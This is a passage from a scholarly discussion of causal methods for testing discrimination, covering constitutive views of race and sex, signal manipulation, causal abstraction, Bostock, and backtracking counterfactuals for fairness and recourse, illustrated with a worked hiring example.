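Feedback over time, which Tang and colleagues exclude from their method, creates further errors. Suppose employees with a rating of 70 or more get assignments that add a full year of experience, and others get assignments that add half a year. The woman's rating is 65, so a year later she has 5.5 years of experience and a rating of 50 + 27.5 − 10 = 67.5. If an analyst removes the deduction from the second rating alone, she gets 77.5. But without the deduction in the first year, her first rating would have been 75, which would have given her six years of experience and a second rating of 80. A model of both years could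 recover the 2.5-point difference if the analyst knows how ratings affect later work.

### How much has to be constitutive

The objection depends on a strong version of the claim that society creates race. In the version Mossé and colleagues call thin, social classification gives race its importance, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. Schooling, employment and income are then separate from race and can be its effects. In the thick version, social facts about a person are also part of their race. For this version they cite the philosopher Charles Mills, whose seven criteria include culture, experience and how a person identifies, and Taylor, who includes a person's social position in areas such as employment and housing.

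Even the thick version does not make every variable in a model part of race or sex. A general expectation that women do worse work may be part of women's social status, but one supervisor's rating of one woman last year is not part of her sex, since she would still have been a woman if the supervisor had rated her fairly. The company's own decision is a clearer case because, as Mossé and colleagues point out, a decision that nobody has made yet cannot already be part of an applicant's race.

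Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for which features are constitutive. They say that papal infallibility may not be part of being Catholic, and that their argument applies only if it is. A modeller can therefore accept that some features are constitutive but deny that any particular arrow involves one. The meaning of sex can also change by degrees. Equal numbers of women and men in mathematics would change it somewhat, but this would invalidate a particular calculation only if it noticeably changed the other equations. Researchers would have to study people's behaviour to find out whether it did.

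The strength of the objection also depends on the attribute.

- **Religion** is the most favourable case, because certain beliefs and practices are part of belonging to a religion. An employer could not defend itself by saying that it rejected someone for attending Mass and not for being Catholic. But people also convert, so changing someone's religion is easier to imagine than changing their race.
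- **Age** in years is separate from how people treat someone of that age. Being a child is different. Mossé and colleagues discuss Oona, whose parents will not let her watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". This explanation refers to norms about childhood as well as to her age, so the objection applies to the status of being a child but hardly to the number of years.
- **Disability** combines the two. We can separate a hearing loss from an employer's response to it, but whether the loss prevents someone from doing a job depends partly on how the employer organises the work.

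Pregnancy shows that a constitutive relation can be physical. Kohler-Hausmann considers an employer who says it dismissed a woman because she needed physical accommodations, not because she was pregnant. Those needs come from the bodily changes that pregnancy consists of, so the employer's distinction fails. The objection is most useful in cases like this, where an employer presents part of a protected attribute as a neutral reason. It is less convincing for the experience gap in the hiring example, because having five years of experience instead of seven is not part of being a woman in the way that bodily changes are part of being pregnant.

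### Diagrams of constitutive relations

Kohler-Hausmann proposes replacing the causal definition with one under which an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept, such as brutality, that both describes and judges an act. She argues that applying the concept requires an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated, but she does not supply either.

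Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest that a constitutive diagram of sex could show which practices, beliefs and social patterns make sex the category it is, including the association between mathematics and men. People could then debate whether a university that admits students by department is acting on that association unfairly. They could also use the diagram to ask a different counterfactual question, about how the meaning of being a woman would change if some of those practices changed.

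This is closer to changing a mechanism than to switching an attribute. If we suppose that supervisors stop marking women down, we change how people treat women and leave their sex as it is. Tang and colleagues, however, hold the other mechanisms fixed, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann expect them to change along with the category.

A company could not yet use a constitutive diagram to score an applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not work one out for race or sex, and they give no method for estimating how much one social practice would change if another changed. In the hiring example, the diagram might show that employers' past exclusion of women is part of what it means to be a woman in that field. The company would still have to decide whether to compensate the applicant for her two missing years. Users of path-specific fairness have to make the same judgement when they label the arrow from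 sex to experience.

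## Replies based on perceptions, signals and levels of description

Defenders of causal tests have mostly answered this objection by specifying more exactly what a test changes. According to the accounts below, a researcher who changes the name on a résumé changes what an employer perceives, one element of race, or a signal of race, but not anyone's race itself.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

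Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. Researchers can't change an applicant's race, but they can change what an employer believes about it. The proposal also addresses post-treatment bias, the error of controlling for something the cause under study has already influenced. Almost everything about an adult comes after they acquired their race, so controlling for education may remove part of race's effect. If the cause is instead the employer's perception, the applicant's education comes first, so researchers can hold it constant.

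In the hiring example, if the cause begins when the company opens the woman's file, only the company's formula takes "man" as its input, and her score rises from 69 to 75. This is the edge intervention on A → S, which leaves out her supervisors' bias and the experience gap.

In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner accepts that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. Employers usually don't have to answer for discrimination that occurred before someone applied. But if a university's female students show less interest in sport, stereotypes probably shaped that interest, so we may not want the university to give women's teams less money because of it.

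The starting point therefore depends on what the decision-maker is responsible for. If the woman's last supervisor worked for the same company, the company would be responsible for the rating too. The cause would then begin when the supervisor first met her, and switching both perceptions would give her 85. Choosing the starting point involves the same judgement as labelling arrows fair or unfair.

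Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that perception cannot replace race throughout a causal model. An employer's perception of an applicant today cannot explain why the applicant went to a worse school years ago. Researchers can also tell that a hiring committee discriminated without knowing who on it noticed the applicant's race, or when. These objections matter little if the aim is only to study one decision.

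A more serious objection is that perceiving someone's race is not separate from perceiving what they are doing. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. They see a witch casting a spell if she has warts and a pointed hat, and someone talking to herself if she has neither. Her appearance changes what they take her to be doing, so "perceiving a witch" and "perceiving the stick move" are not separate inputs.

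Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race works the same way when a prosecutor reads an arrest file. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest than white people would find a file with no prior arrests surprising if the arrestee is Black and ordinary if the arrestee is white. The same record would then mean different things, as a high school diploma did in Kohler-Hausmann's example. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black.

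Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges and records matched. They took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and noted that their measure left out discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination is part of what race means to a prosecutor, so researchers cannot set it aside. If police arrest Black people more readily, a prosecutor might reasonably give less weight to a Black arrestee's record, and would then charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with matching records. Whether this is discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to treat such records.

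Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not deny that researchers can test for discrimination. Their argument most weakens studies that find no gap, because researchers who match people on their records are deciding which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. A study that matches people on something else might find a gap.

### Changing one element of race

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. They describe two research designs. One measures how people respond to a racial cue, such as a name. The other compares people within a racial group who differ in one element that could be changed.

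In the lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) advise choosing elements that are part of race, closely correlated with it, and changeable. Surnames fit these criteria, since about 90 per cent of people called Washington are Black and 98 per cent of people called Yoder are white. An element's importance can vary between places. They cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation in Haiti than racial categories did, because most people there identify as Black. In Guatemala, where people divide more evenly between Indigenous and Mestizo identities, the categories mattered more.

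Wasow and Sen call their approach a partial solution, and its main gap is that it does not explain how the elements of race relate to race as a whole. Weinberger illustrates this with the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who left out names such as Maurice and Jerome. These names are disproportionately African-American, but people in a survey did not recognise them as such. If a name mattered simply as an element of race, Maurice would have worked as well as Jamal. It was useless for the experiment because employers would not have inferred the applicant's race from it.

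Kohler-Hausmann also objects that changing one element may change what the others mean. Mossé and colleagues give the example of a study that sends out so many résumés from applicants called Jamal that people in the city start to see the name differently. As with changes to a single mechanism, the problem is slight when the change is small.

Sen and Wasow's approach is local, like a mechanism-level intervention, but it changes an input, not how the employer responds to it. It also leaves out the effects of the other elements of race. Adding up the effects found in separate studies of names, skin tone and neighbourhood would not necessarily give the effect of race, for the same reason that the effects of single arrows need not add up to the effect of the full switch.

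### Changing a signal of race

Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race and not as a part of it. In the simplest case, a category C influences a signal S, which influences an outcome Y:

C → S → Y

A hard intervention on S would cut the arrow from C. For example, if everyone drew their name from a hat, names would carry no information about race. In what Weinberger calls a signal manipulation, the researcher leaves C alone but gives S the value it would have had if C had been different, then compares Y(S(c)) with Y(S(c′)). The applicant is still Black, but the employer reads the name a white applicant would probably have had. This comparison gives the path-specific effect of race through the name.

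Weinberger compares this to testing whether buyers care if a painting is authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see how much less people offer. Authenticity matters only because of social conventions, yet being authentic is different from being labelled authentic. Similarly, race could be a status that society creates and still be distinct from the signs by which people recognise it.

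Researchers can also block a signal instead of changing it. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers take race into account. Of the designs discussed so far, this comes closest to a mechanism-level intervention. Darkness keeps the officer's decision from depending on any driver's race, just as feeding the same reference point into an arrow for everyone keeps the arrow from carrying information.

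Signal manipulation works less well when people meet in person. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many people in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Viewers of the real debate may still have been biased, because people may interpret a smile differently depending on who is smiling. A fairer test might have the man smile less, but then the researchers would also have to consider his voice, clothes and posture. Weinberger accepts that once the list of signals becomes open-ended, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. Signal manipulation also cannot determine the boundary between race and social class, because the choice of signal already assumes where that boundary lies.

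Mossé and colleagues object that Weinberger avoids the modularity problem only by treating everything that might be part of race as a signal of it. If a person's university, income and social position are all signals, little remains of race except appearance and ancestry. This is the thin view of race, but the modularity problem arises on the thick view. The objection is fair against a general account of race. A résumé experiment requires only the weaker claim that a name is separate from race, which is plausible, since a Black man called Greg is no less Black than one called Jamal.

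Like Greiner and Rubin's approach, a test that changes only the name leaves out earlier disadvantage. If discrimination at school gave an applicant worse qualifications, both versions of the résumé list those qualifications. Weinberger defends this omission on the moral assumption that, in this case, an employer may take qualifications into account.

### Race and its parts in separate models

Mossé and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by the objectors and their opponents, that race, names and callbacks all belong in the same causal model. They describe race as a higher-level summary of lower-level attributes, much as "red" summarises many shades. They put the summary and the attributes in separate models, connected by a mapping.

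In the example of the bird trained to peck at anything red, the detailed model has an arrow from an object's shade to pecking, and the simple model has an arrow from its colour to pecking. The mapping τ turns crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if the order of intervening and mapping makes no difference:

1. Intervene first. In the detailed model, change a crimson object to cyan, and the bird stops pecking. Then map the result to the simple model, which gives a blue object and no pecking.
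2. Map first. In the simple model, the crimson object is red. Then change red to blue, and the bird stops pecking.

The results agree, as they would for scarlet and turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. It would fail if the experimenter had trained the bird to peck only at crimson. Painting a blue object crimson would then make the bird peck, but painting it scarlet would not, so "changing it to red" would have no single effect.

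Colour and shade violated modularity when both were variables in one model. Here each model contains only one of them, so each model can be modular. The link between the models is supposed to be inseparable, because a change of shade from crimson to cyan is a change of colour.

Applied to race, one mapping takes all of a person's attributes, including social ones, and gives their race. A second mapping takes the same attributes and gives a résumé, discarding whatever a résumé doesn't include. If both mappings are consistent, then

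P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

where the two résumés differ only in the name. The experiment then measures the effect of race even if names are part of race. People who think race is purely a matter of ancestry can use the same method, with a shorter list of attributes in the mapping.

### When consistency fails

Consistency is a strong requirement, as an invented example shows. An employer reads résumés that can indicate an applicant's race through the name or through membership of a Black student society. The simple model counts a résumé as Black if it has either feature.

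| Change to a white applicant's résumé | Callback rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | |
| Different name | 8% | −4 |
| Student society added | 11% | −1 |
| Both | 7% | −5 |

All three changes turn "white" into "Black" in the simple model, but they have different effects. The simple model can have only one callback rate for Black applicants, so it cannot match the detailed model.

Averaging does not solve the problem. Suppose that among résumés that count as Black, 60 per cent have only the name, 10 per cent have only the society and 30 per cent have both. Their average callback rate is 8 per cent, four points below the rate for white applicants. If instead 10 per cent have only the name and 60 per cent have only the society, the average is 9.5 per cent and the gap shrinks to 2.5 points, even though the employer treats every résumé as before.

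Mossé and colleagues would accept approximate consistency, where the average effect is very close to almost all of the separate effects, but that is not the case here. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes how broad age categories can also hide differences within them. A lender might treat people under 30 and people over 60 equally well on average, while people aged 20 to 25 do much worse.

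One repair is to divide "Black" into three categories, but then the simple model is hardly simpler than the detailed one. Another is to define race by the name alone and make membership of the society a separate variable. This restores consistency, because changing the name then lowers the rate by four points for both non-members (from 12 to 8 per cent) and members (from 11 to 7). But the one-point penalty for joining a Black student society no longer counts as an effect of race, although it looks like racial discrimination. A mapping can therefore pass the consistency test and still leave out something it should include.

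It is an open question whether any mapping is consistent enough for race across many settings, and Mossé and colleagues regard the question as largely empirical. Tolbert doubts that race has uniform effects, which is a reason to think that no mapping is consistent enough. The proposal also still requires the detailed model to be modular, so that an analyst can change one attribute without thereby changing another. This is easy with the lines of a résumé but harder with income and social position. Mossé and colleagues also set aside the possibility that race, class and gender are each part of one another, with no more basic attributes underneath.

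### Which attributes should change together

Even with an agreed mapping, someone has to decide which of a person's attributes to change along with the protected one. *Bostock v. Clayton County* turned on this choice. The county had fired Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league. Suppose an employer fires everyone who is attracted to their own sex:

| Employee | Outcome |
|---|---|
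| Man attracted to men | fired |
| Woman attracted to men | kept |
| Woman attracted to women | fired |
| Man attracted to women | kept |

The majority compared the man attracted to men with the woman attracted to men, and Justice Alito compared him with the woman attracted to women. OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County* reports Alito's complaint that the majority's two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex. They do, but his own pair differ in which sex they are attracted to, as well as in sex. If we describe employees by their sex and the sex they are attracted to, changing only their sex gives the majority's comparison. If we describe them by their sex and whether they are attracted to their own sex, it gives Alito's. Both descriptions cover all four combinations of sex and attraction, so changing one thing at a time does not determine which comparison to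 use.

Consistency also fails here if gender has only the values "man" and "woman", because changing the man to a woman can lead to either outcome. Mossé and colleagues suggest a variable with four values, which divides men and women into those who conform to gender norms and those who do not. Having a same-sex partner counts as not conforming. Gender then has an effect under the employer's rule, because a man who stops conforming loses his job. The dissenters would reject this mapping because they do not consider sexual orientation part of sex. Consistency is a reason to use the four-value variable for this employer, but it cannot establish that the law protects all four values.

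The Supreme Court reached its decision without such a broad idea of gender. The parties had accepted that "sex" in the 1964 statute meant biological distinctions between male and female. The majority held that an employer breaks the law if it intentionally fires someone based even partly on sex. It cited an earlier case in which a company was liable for refusing to hire women with young children, even though it hired many other women and being a parent also mattered. Justice Kavanaugh relied instead on ordinary language, in which the men lost their jobs "because they were gay, not because they were men".

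The in-person audit with matched clothing raises the same issue in experimental design. Suppose an employer offers jobs to 50 per cent of women in skirts, 50 per cent of men in suits and 20 per cent of men in skirts. A study that dresses each actor conventionally finds no gap, while a study that dresses both in skirts finds a gap of 30 percentage points. Both results are correct because the studies compare the women with differently dressed men.

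If dress and gender have to be separate variables in one model, a researcher who puts both actors in skirts implies that dress is not part of gender, which is an odd assumption in a study of how employers treat men who break gender norms. With two levels of description, the researcher can accept that dress is part of gender and still keep it the same for both actors, to compare conforming women with non-conforming men. In this framework, changing a feature counts as a way of changing the category only if the feature is part of the category, but the researcher doesn't have to change every such feature.

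Mossé and colleagues conclude that the choice is partly normative, because it depends on who deserves the same treatment as whom. Someone who thinks employers should treat Black graduates of mostly white schools like white graduates of those schools can learn something from comparing the two groups, even if the Black graduates are unusual. A gap in that one comparison is enough to show discrimination, but to conclude that there is none, a researcher would have to check every comparison that matters morally, with a study large enough to detect small differences. Even then, a résumé study would miss discrimination at the interview.

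### What this implies for the hiring example

The hiring example contains several ways of replacing the woman with a man, and they have different effects on her score.

| Male counterpart | Experience | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Same experience, fair rating | 5 | 75 | 85 |
| Typical consequences of being male | 7 | 85 | 99 |

If experience and ratings are part of what sex is, the three rows are lower-level ways of making the same higher-level change, and consistency fails. If they are effects of sex, only the last row shows the full effect, and the other two show path-specific effects. Either way, someone has to choose a row on grounds of responsibility. The first row suits a complaint about the company's own formula, and the second suits a complaint about the whole process of evaluation. The third fits only if the company should also make up for the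 experience gap.

The two-level approach makes the local comparisons easier to defend. Path-specific fairness changes the woman's rating and keeps her experience, so it compares her with a man who has five years of experience and a fair rating. He is a possible person, even if he is less typical than the man with seven years. A company can therefore use him as the comparison without claiming that experience is no part of being a woman, which path-specific fairness had seemed to require. The company still has to argue that he and the woman deserve the same score.

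Mossé and colleagues also describe a causal question, much like the one Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggested, in which the norms that make up the category are different but the woman is not replaced with a man. To answer it, they change the mapping between the levels and then work out the effects. If people did not expect mainly women to care for children, for example, a woman might have had seven years of experience instead of five. This change affects everyone who follows the norm, unlike a repair to one company's ratings. Mossé and colleagues do not say which question a test for discrimination should use.

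## Counterfactuals that keep the attribute fixed

A test for discrimination can also hold fixed both a person's attribute and the way people respond to it. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) ask what else would have had to be different for someone to get another outcome, given their actual race or sex. They avoid changing race partly because it is often unclear what the change would involve. They also note that census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace help to define one another, so an analyst cannot easily change one alone.

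Suppose the company in the hiring example hires anyone who scores at least 83. The woman scored 69, and would have scored 99 as a man. Bynum and colleagues would keep her sex fixed and look for other circumstances in which she would have reached 83.

### Same equations, different starting conditions

A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation in the causal model and changes the values of the background factors. For a woman, the hiring equations reduce to S = 62 + 7U₁ + U₂, so she scores 83 whenever 7U₁ + U₂ = 21. The table shows three ways this could happen.

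| Change | U₁ | U₂ | Experience | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 5 | 65 | 69 |
| More experience | 3 | 0 | 7 | 75 | 83 |
| Better rating for other reasons | 1 | 14 | 5 | 79 | 83 |
| Some of both | 2 | 7 | 6 | 77 | 83 |

Infinitely many other combinations would also work. To choose among them, the analyst needs a rule for how far the background factors may move. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* expresses the rule as a probability distribution, P_B(U* | U), over alternative values U* for each set of actual values U. Together with the ordinary distribution of background factors, it gives a joint distribution:

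P_B(U*, U) = P_B(U* | U) P(U)

The calculation then has three steps.

1. Keep only the pairs in which U fits the person's record and U* produces the imagined outcome.
2. Add up the probabilities over U, which leaves a distribution for U* alone.
3. Put U* through the unchanged equations to find the person's other variables.

One common rule uses a normal distribution centred on the actual values. If its standard deviation is seven times as large for U₂ as for U₁, the last row of the table is the most likely way for the woman to reach 83. If it is far smaller for U₂ than for U₁, the most likely way is close to the second row.

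Backtracking and intervention can give different answers to the same question, such as what the woman would have scored with a rating of 85. An intervention sets the rating to 85 and leaves her experience at five years, so she scores 89. If we backtrack and attribute the higher rating to experience, she must have had nine years, and she scores 97. If we attribute it to U₂, she scores 89, as under the intervention. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that one of the possible backtracking answers always matches the interventional one if a person's record determines their background factors exactly.

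A backtracking counterfactual can still change someone's sex. The equation for sex is A = Uₐ, so an analyst could suppose a different Uₐ, keep U₁ and U₂, and get 99 as before. Bynum and colleagues avoid this by holding Uₐ fixed.

### Opportunity and effort

Bynum and colleagues divide the background factors into those a person could change, m, and those they could not, n. In their main rule, the changeable factors take fresh values from the population and the others stay as they are:

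P_B(m*, n* | m, n) = P(m*) if n* = n, and 0 otherwise

The analyst also chooses an opportunity set, O, which contains the changeable variables that matter for the decision. A person's counterfactual opportunity to get an outcome y* is the distribution

P(O* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a)

This distribution describes the values O could take if this person, with their actual attribute, got y*. A predictor provides equal opportunity to that person if the distribution matches the population's, P(O* | Ŷ* = y*), for every outcome. The required effort is the distance between the person's actual O and their counterfactual opportunity, measured by a cost function the analyst chooses. *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, describes the idea as whether changing the prediction would place "an undue burden" on the person.

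The simplest example is an employer who hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. Suppose qualifications follow a standard normal distribution in both groups and the threshold is zero. If we draw qualifications afresh, they average 0 among majority hires, half of whom are below the threshold, and 0.8 among minority hires. Opportunity is therefore unequal, and we can show this without changing anyone's group.

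In our hiring example, suppose O contains U₁ and U₂. The company hires women if 7U₁ + U₂ is at least 21, and men if it is at least −9. These thresholds differ by 30 points, the same difference we found by switching the woman's sex, and this difference still combines the same three sources.

Fresh draws also make the measure of opportunity less individual than its definition suggests. If two women have the same unchangeable factors, they have the same counterfactual opportunity, however much their records differ. Only the measure of effort depends on where each woman starts.

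### Hiring simulations and law school grades

Bynum and colleagues simulated two hiring datasets of 500 people each, with age group as the protected attribute. Two qualifications, X₁ and X₂, help determine later job success. Both depend on a hidden factor that people can change and that is unrelated to age. In the second dataset, X₁ also depends on age-related circumstances that people cannot change, so one age group averages a point higher on X₁. The researchers trained linear regressions on different subsets of the variables, always leaving out age. Their opportunity set contained both qualifications and the changeable factor.

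In the first dataset, every model that used only changeable variables passed the test of equal opportunity. In the second, no model passed, and even random predictions would fail. Random predictions do not depend on qualifications, so the people they favour have the same distribution of X₁ as the rest of their age group, and one group's values are still higher. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would require changing whatever made X₁ unequal. If the analyst considers the inequality acceptable and removes X₁ from the opportunity set, a model can pass by using neither X₁ nor the age-related circumstances.

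The effort needed to change an individual's prediction varied widely and was greater in the second dataset, but when the researchers compared whole groups, the first dataset often required more effort. In both datasets, changing the prediction was usually harder for one age group than for the other. These figures include changes from a favourable prediction to an unfavourable one, which few applicants would want. The researchers note that a cost function could exclude those changes.

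Bynum and colleagues also tested four predictors on a sample of 5,000 records from the law school data, comparing majority and minority students. One predictor was random, one used all the data, one left out race and sex, and one was counterfactually fair by the 2017 method. They report that the random and counterfactually fair predictors passed when the opportunity set contained only the background terms for LSAT scores and GPA. We should expect the fair predictor to pass, because it uses only those terms and the model assumes they are independent of race. The terms that lead to a high prediction are therefore the same for everyone. When the LSAT score itself was added to the opportunity set, all four predictors failed.

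These results help show where inequality arises, but they make the criterion a poor check on a company's formula, because if even random predictions fail, the company cannot pass by changing it. When the opportunity set allowed a predictor to pass, the counterfactually fair one passed. The practical difference between the two approaches therefore depends largely on what the analyst includes in the opportunity set.

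### How far the starting conditions may move

Data cannot establish the rule for how background factors move, because nobody observes the same person with two different sets of background factors. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, consider full backtracking too permissive because it allows every background factor to change, including irrelevant ones. They let the analyst choose which factors can move and then test different rules for how far they move.

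They applied this to 200 people in the Adult dataset who a model had predicted would earn $50,000 or less. The table shows the average probability that a person's prediction would become favourable.

| Background factors that can move | Fresh draws | Values close to the actual ones |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Education, type of employer, hours and occupation | 8.2% | 4.1% |
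| All | 8.9% | 5.1% |

In this case, how far the factors could move mattered more than which ones could move. Holding a background factor fixed does not hold the corresponding variable fixed. When only the background factor for education was redrawn, about 77 per cent of the favourable cases involved longer working hours and 63 per cent a different occupation, because both depend on education in the model.

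Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, propose choosing, from the alternative background factors that produce the desired outcome, those with the smallest average squared distance from the actual ones. They tested this only on synthetic models, and they acknowledge that preferring the smallest change is a modelling choice.

The result can depend on units. In the hiring example, the smallest change that takes the woman to 83 adds about two years of experience and raises U₂ by 0.3. If we measure experience in months instead, the smallest change adds six months of experience and raises U₂ by about ten. Fatemi and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each difference by the variable's standard deviation. But this treats a change of one standard deviation as equally large for every variable, though some of these changes may be harder for a person to make than others.

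### Advice to someone who was turned down

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* recommends interventions for recourse, the steps a person could take to obtain a better decision. For example, if a lender advises someone to earn $5,000 more, that person needs to know how the extra income would affect their savings and other features. The paper describes backtracking as more promising for understanding or contesting a decision.

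The two methods can give the same numbers. For example, raising the woman's U₁ by two has the same effect as adding two years to her experience equation. The latter is a soft intervention, the kind Fang and colleagues used to measure effort in lending. But an explanation of how she could have arrived with more experience doesn't necessarily give her a plan she can follow now. De Aguas and Jullum say that recourse also requires features the person can act on and actions that would work.

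Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless use backtracking to advise loan applicants. Their method, BRACE, looks for a new record x* and background factors u* that would get the application approved, while minimising

d(x, x*) + λ d(u, u*)

The first term is the distance between the records, and the second is the distance between the background factors. The test case was a 24-year-old woman in a German credit dataset whom a model had classified as high-risk, and her gender was kept fixed. The table compares changes that would get her classified as low-risk. The monthly repayments it shows ignore interest.

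| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Smallest change to the record | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Smallest change to background factors | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer BRACE to the smallest change to the record because it keeps the monthly repayment closer to the original $90. The last option keeps it even closer, but would require the applicant to be three years older. A small increase in λ lowers the recommended loan by $351. None of this tests for sex discrimination, since Fatemi and colleagues do not compare her with male applicants.

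*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), a study of credit scoring, found that methods for making predictions fairer did not necessarily reduce disparities in recourse. This supports measuring the effort recourse requires separately from predictive fairness, with or without backtracking.

### Whether sex made the difference

Backtracking leaves the equations unchanged, so any bias in them remains. When the woman reaches 83 with two more years of experience, her supervisors and the company still mark her down, and the extra experience offsets part of that bias.

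An unbiased company could give her the same explanation. Without either deduction she would score 85, so a company with a cut-off of 99 would reject her, and two more years of experience would again be enough. The explanation is correct for both companies, but it does not show that only one of them discriminated. To find out whether her sex made the difference, as the test in *Carson* requires, we need to compare her with a man.

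A comparison of effort can provide one, but the result depends on which man we compare the woman with. A man who scored 69 also needs 14 more points, so he and the woman need the same change in their background factors. A man with her background factors scores 99 and needs no change, but comparing her with him in effect switches her sex after all. Bynum and colleagues leave open what the fair baseline for an individual's effort is.

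The method also leaves counterfactual opportunity undefined when discrimination is most extreme. If a company rejects every woman, no change in U₁ or U₂ would get this woman hired. An analyst could reasonably treat her as having no opportunity, but would have to add that rule to the definition.

Bynum and colleagues say that their approach does not require modularity, because it leaves every mechanism unchanged. This removes the worry that changing one mechanism would alter others. But the analyst must still be able to change a woman's experience without changing what it is for her to be a woman. The rule of fresh draws also assumes that the changeable background factors are independent of the fixed ones, including sex. Fawkes and colleagues showed that this independence can fail because of who is included in a dataset.

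Even inferring the woman's background factors requires an assumption about sex. Her U₁ is 1 because the model subtracts two years of experience for being a woman (5 = 6 − 2 + 1). Anyone who denies that sex can be separated from its effects would dispute that subtraction too. This objection applies less to the age simulations, because Bynum and colleagues treat the link between age and circumstances as a statistical association, not an effect of age. But their law school model still includes race and sex in the equations for grades and test scores.
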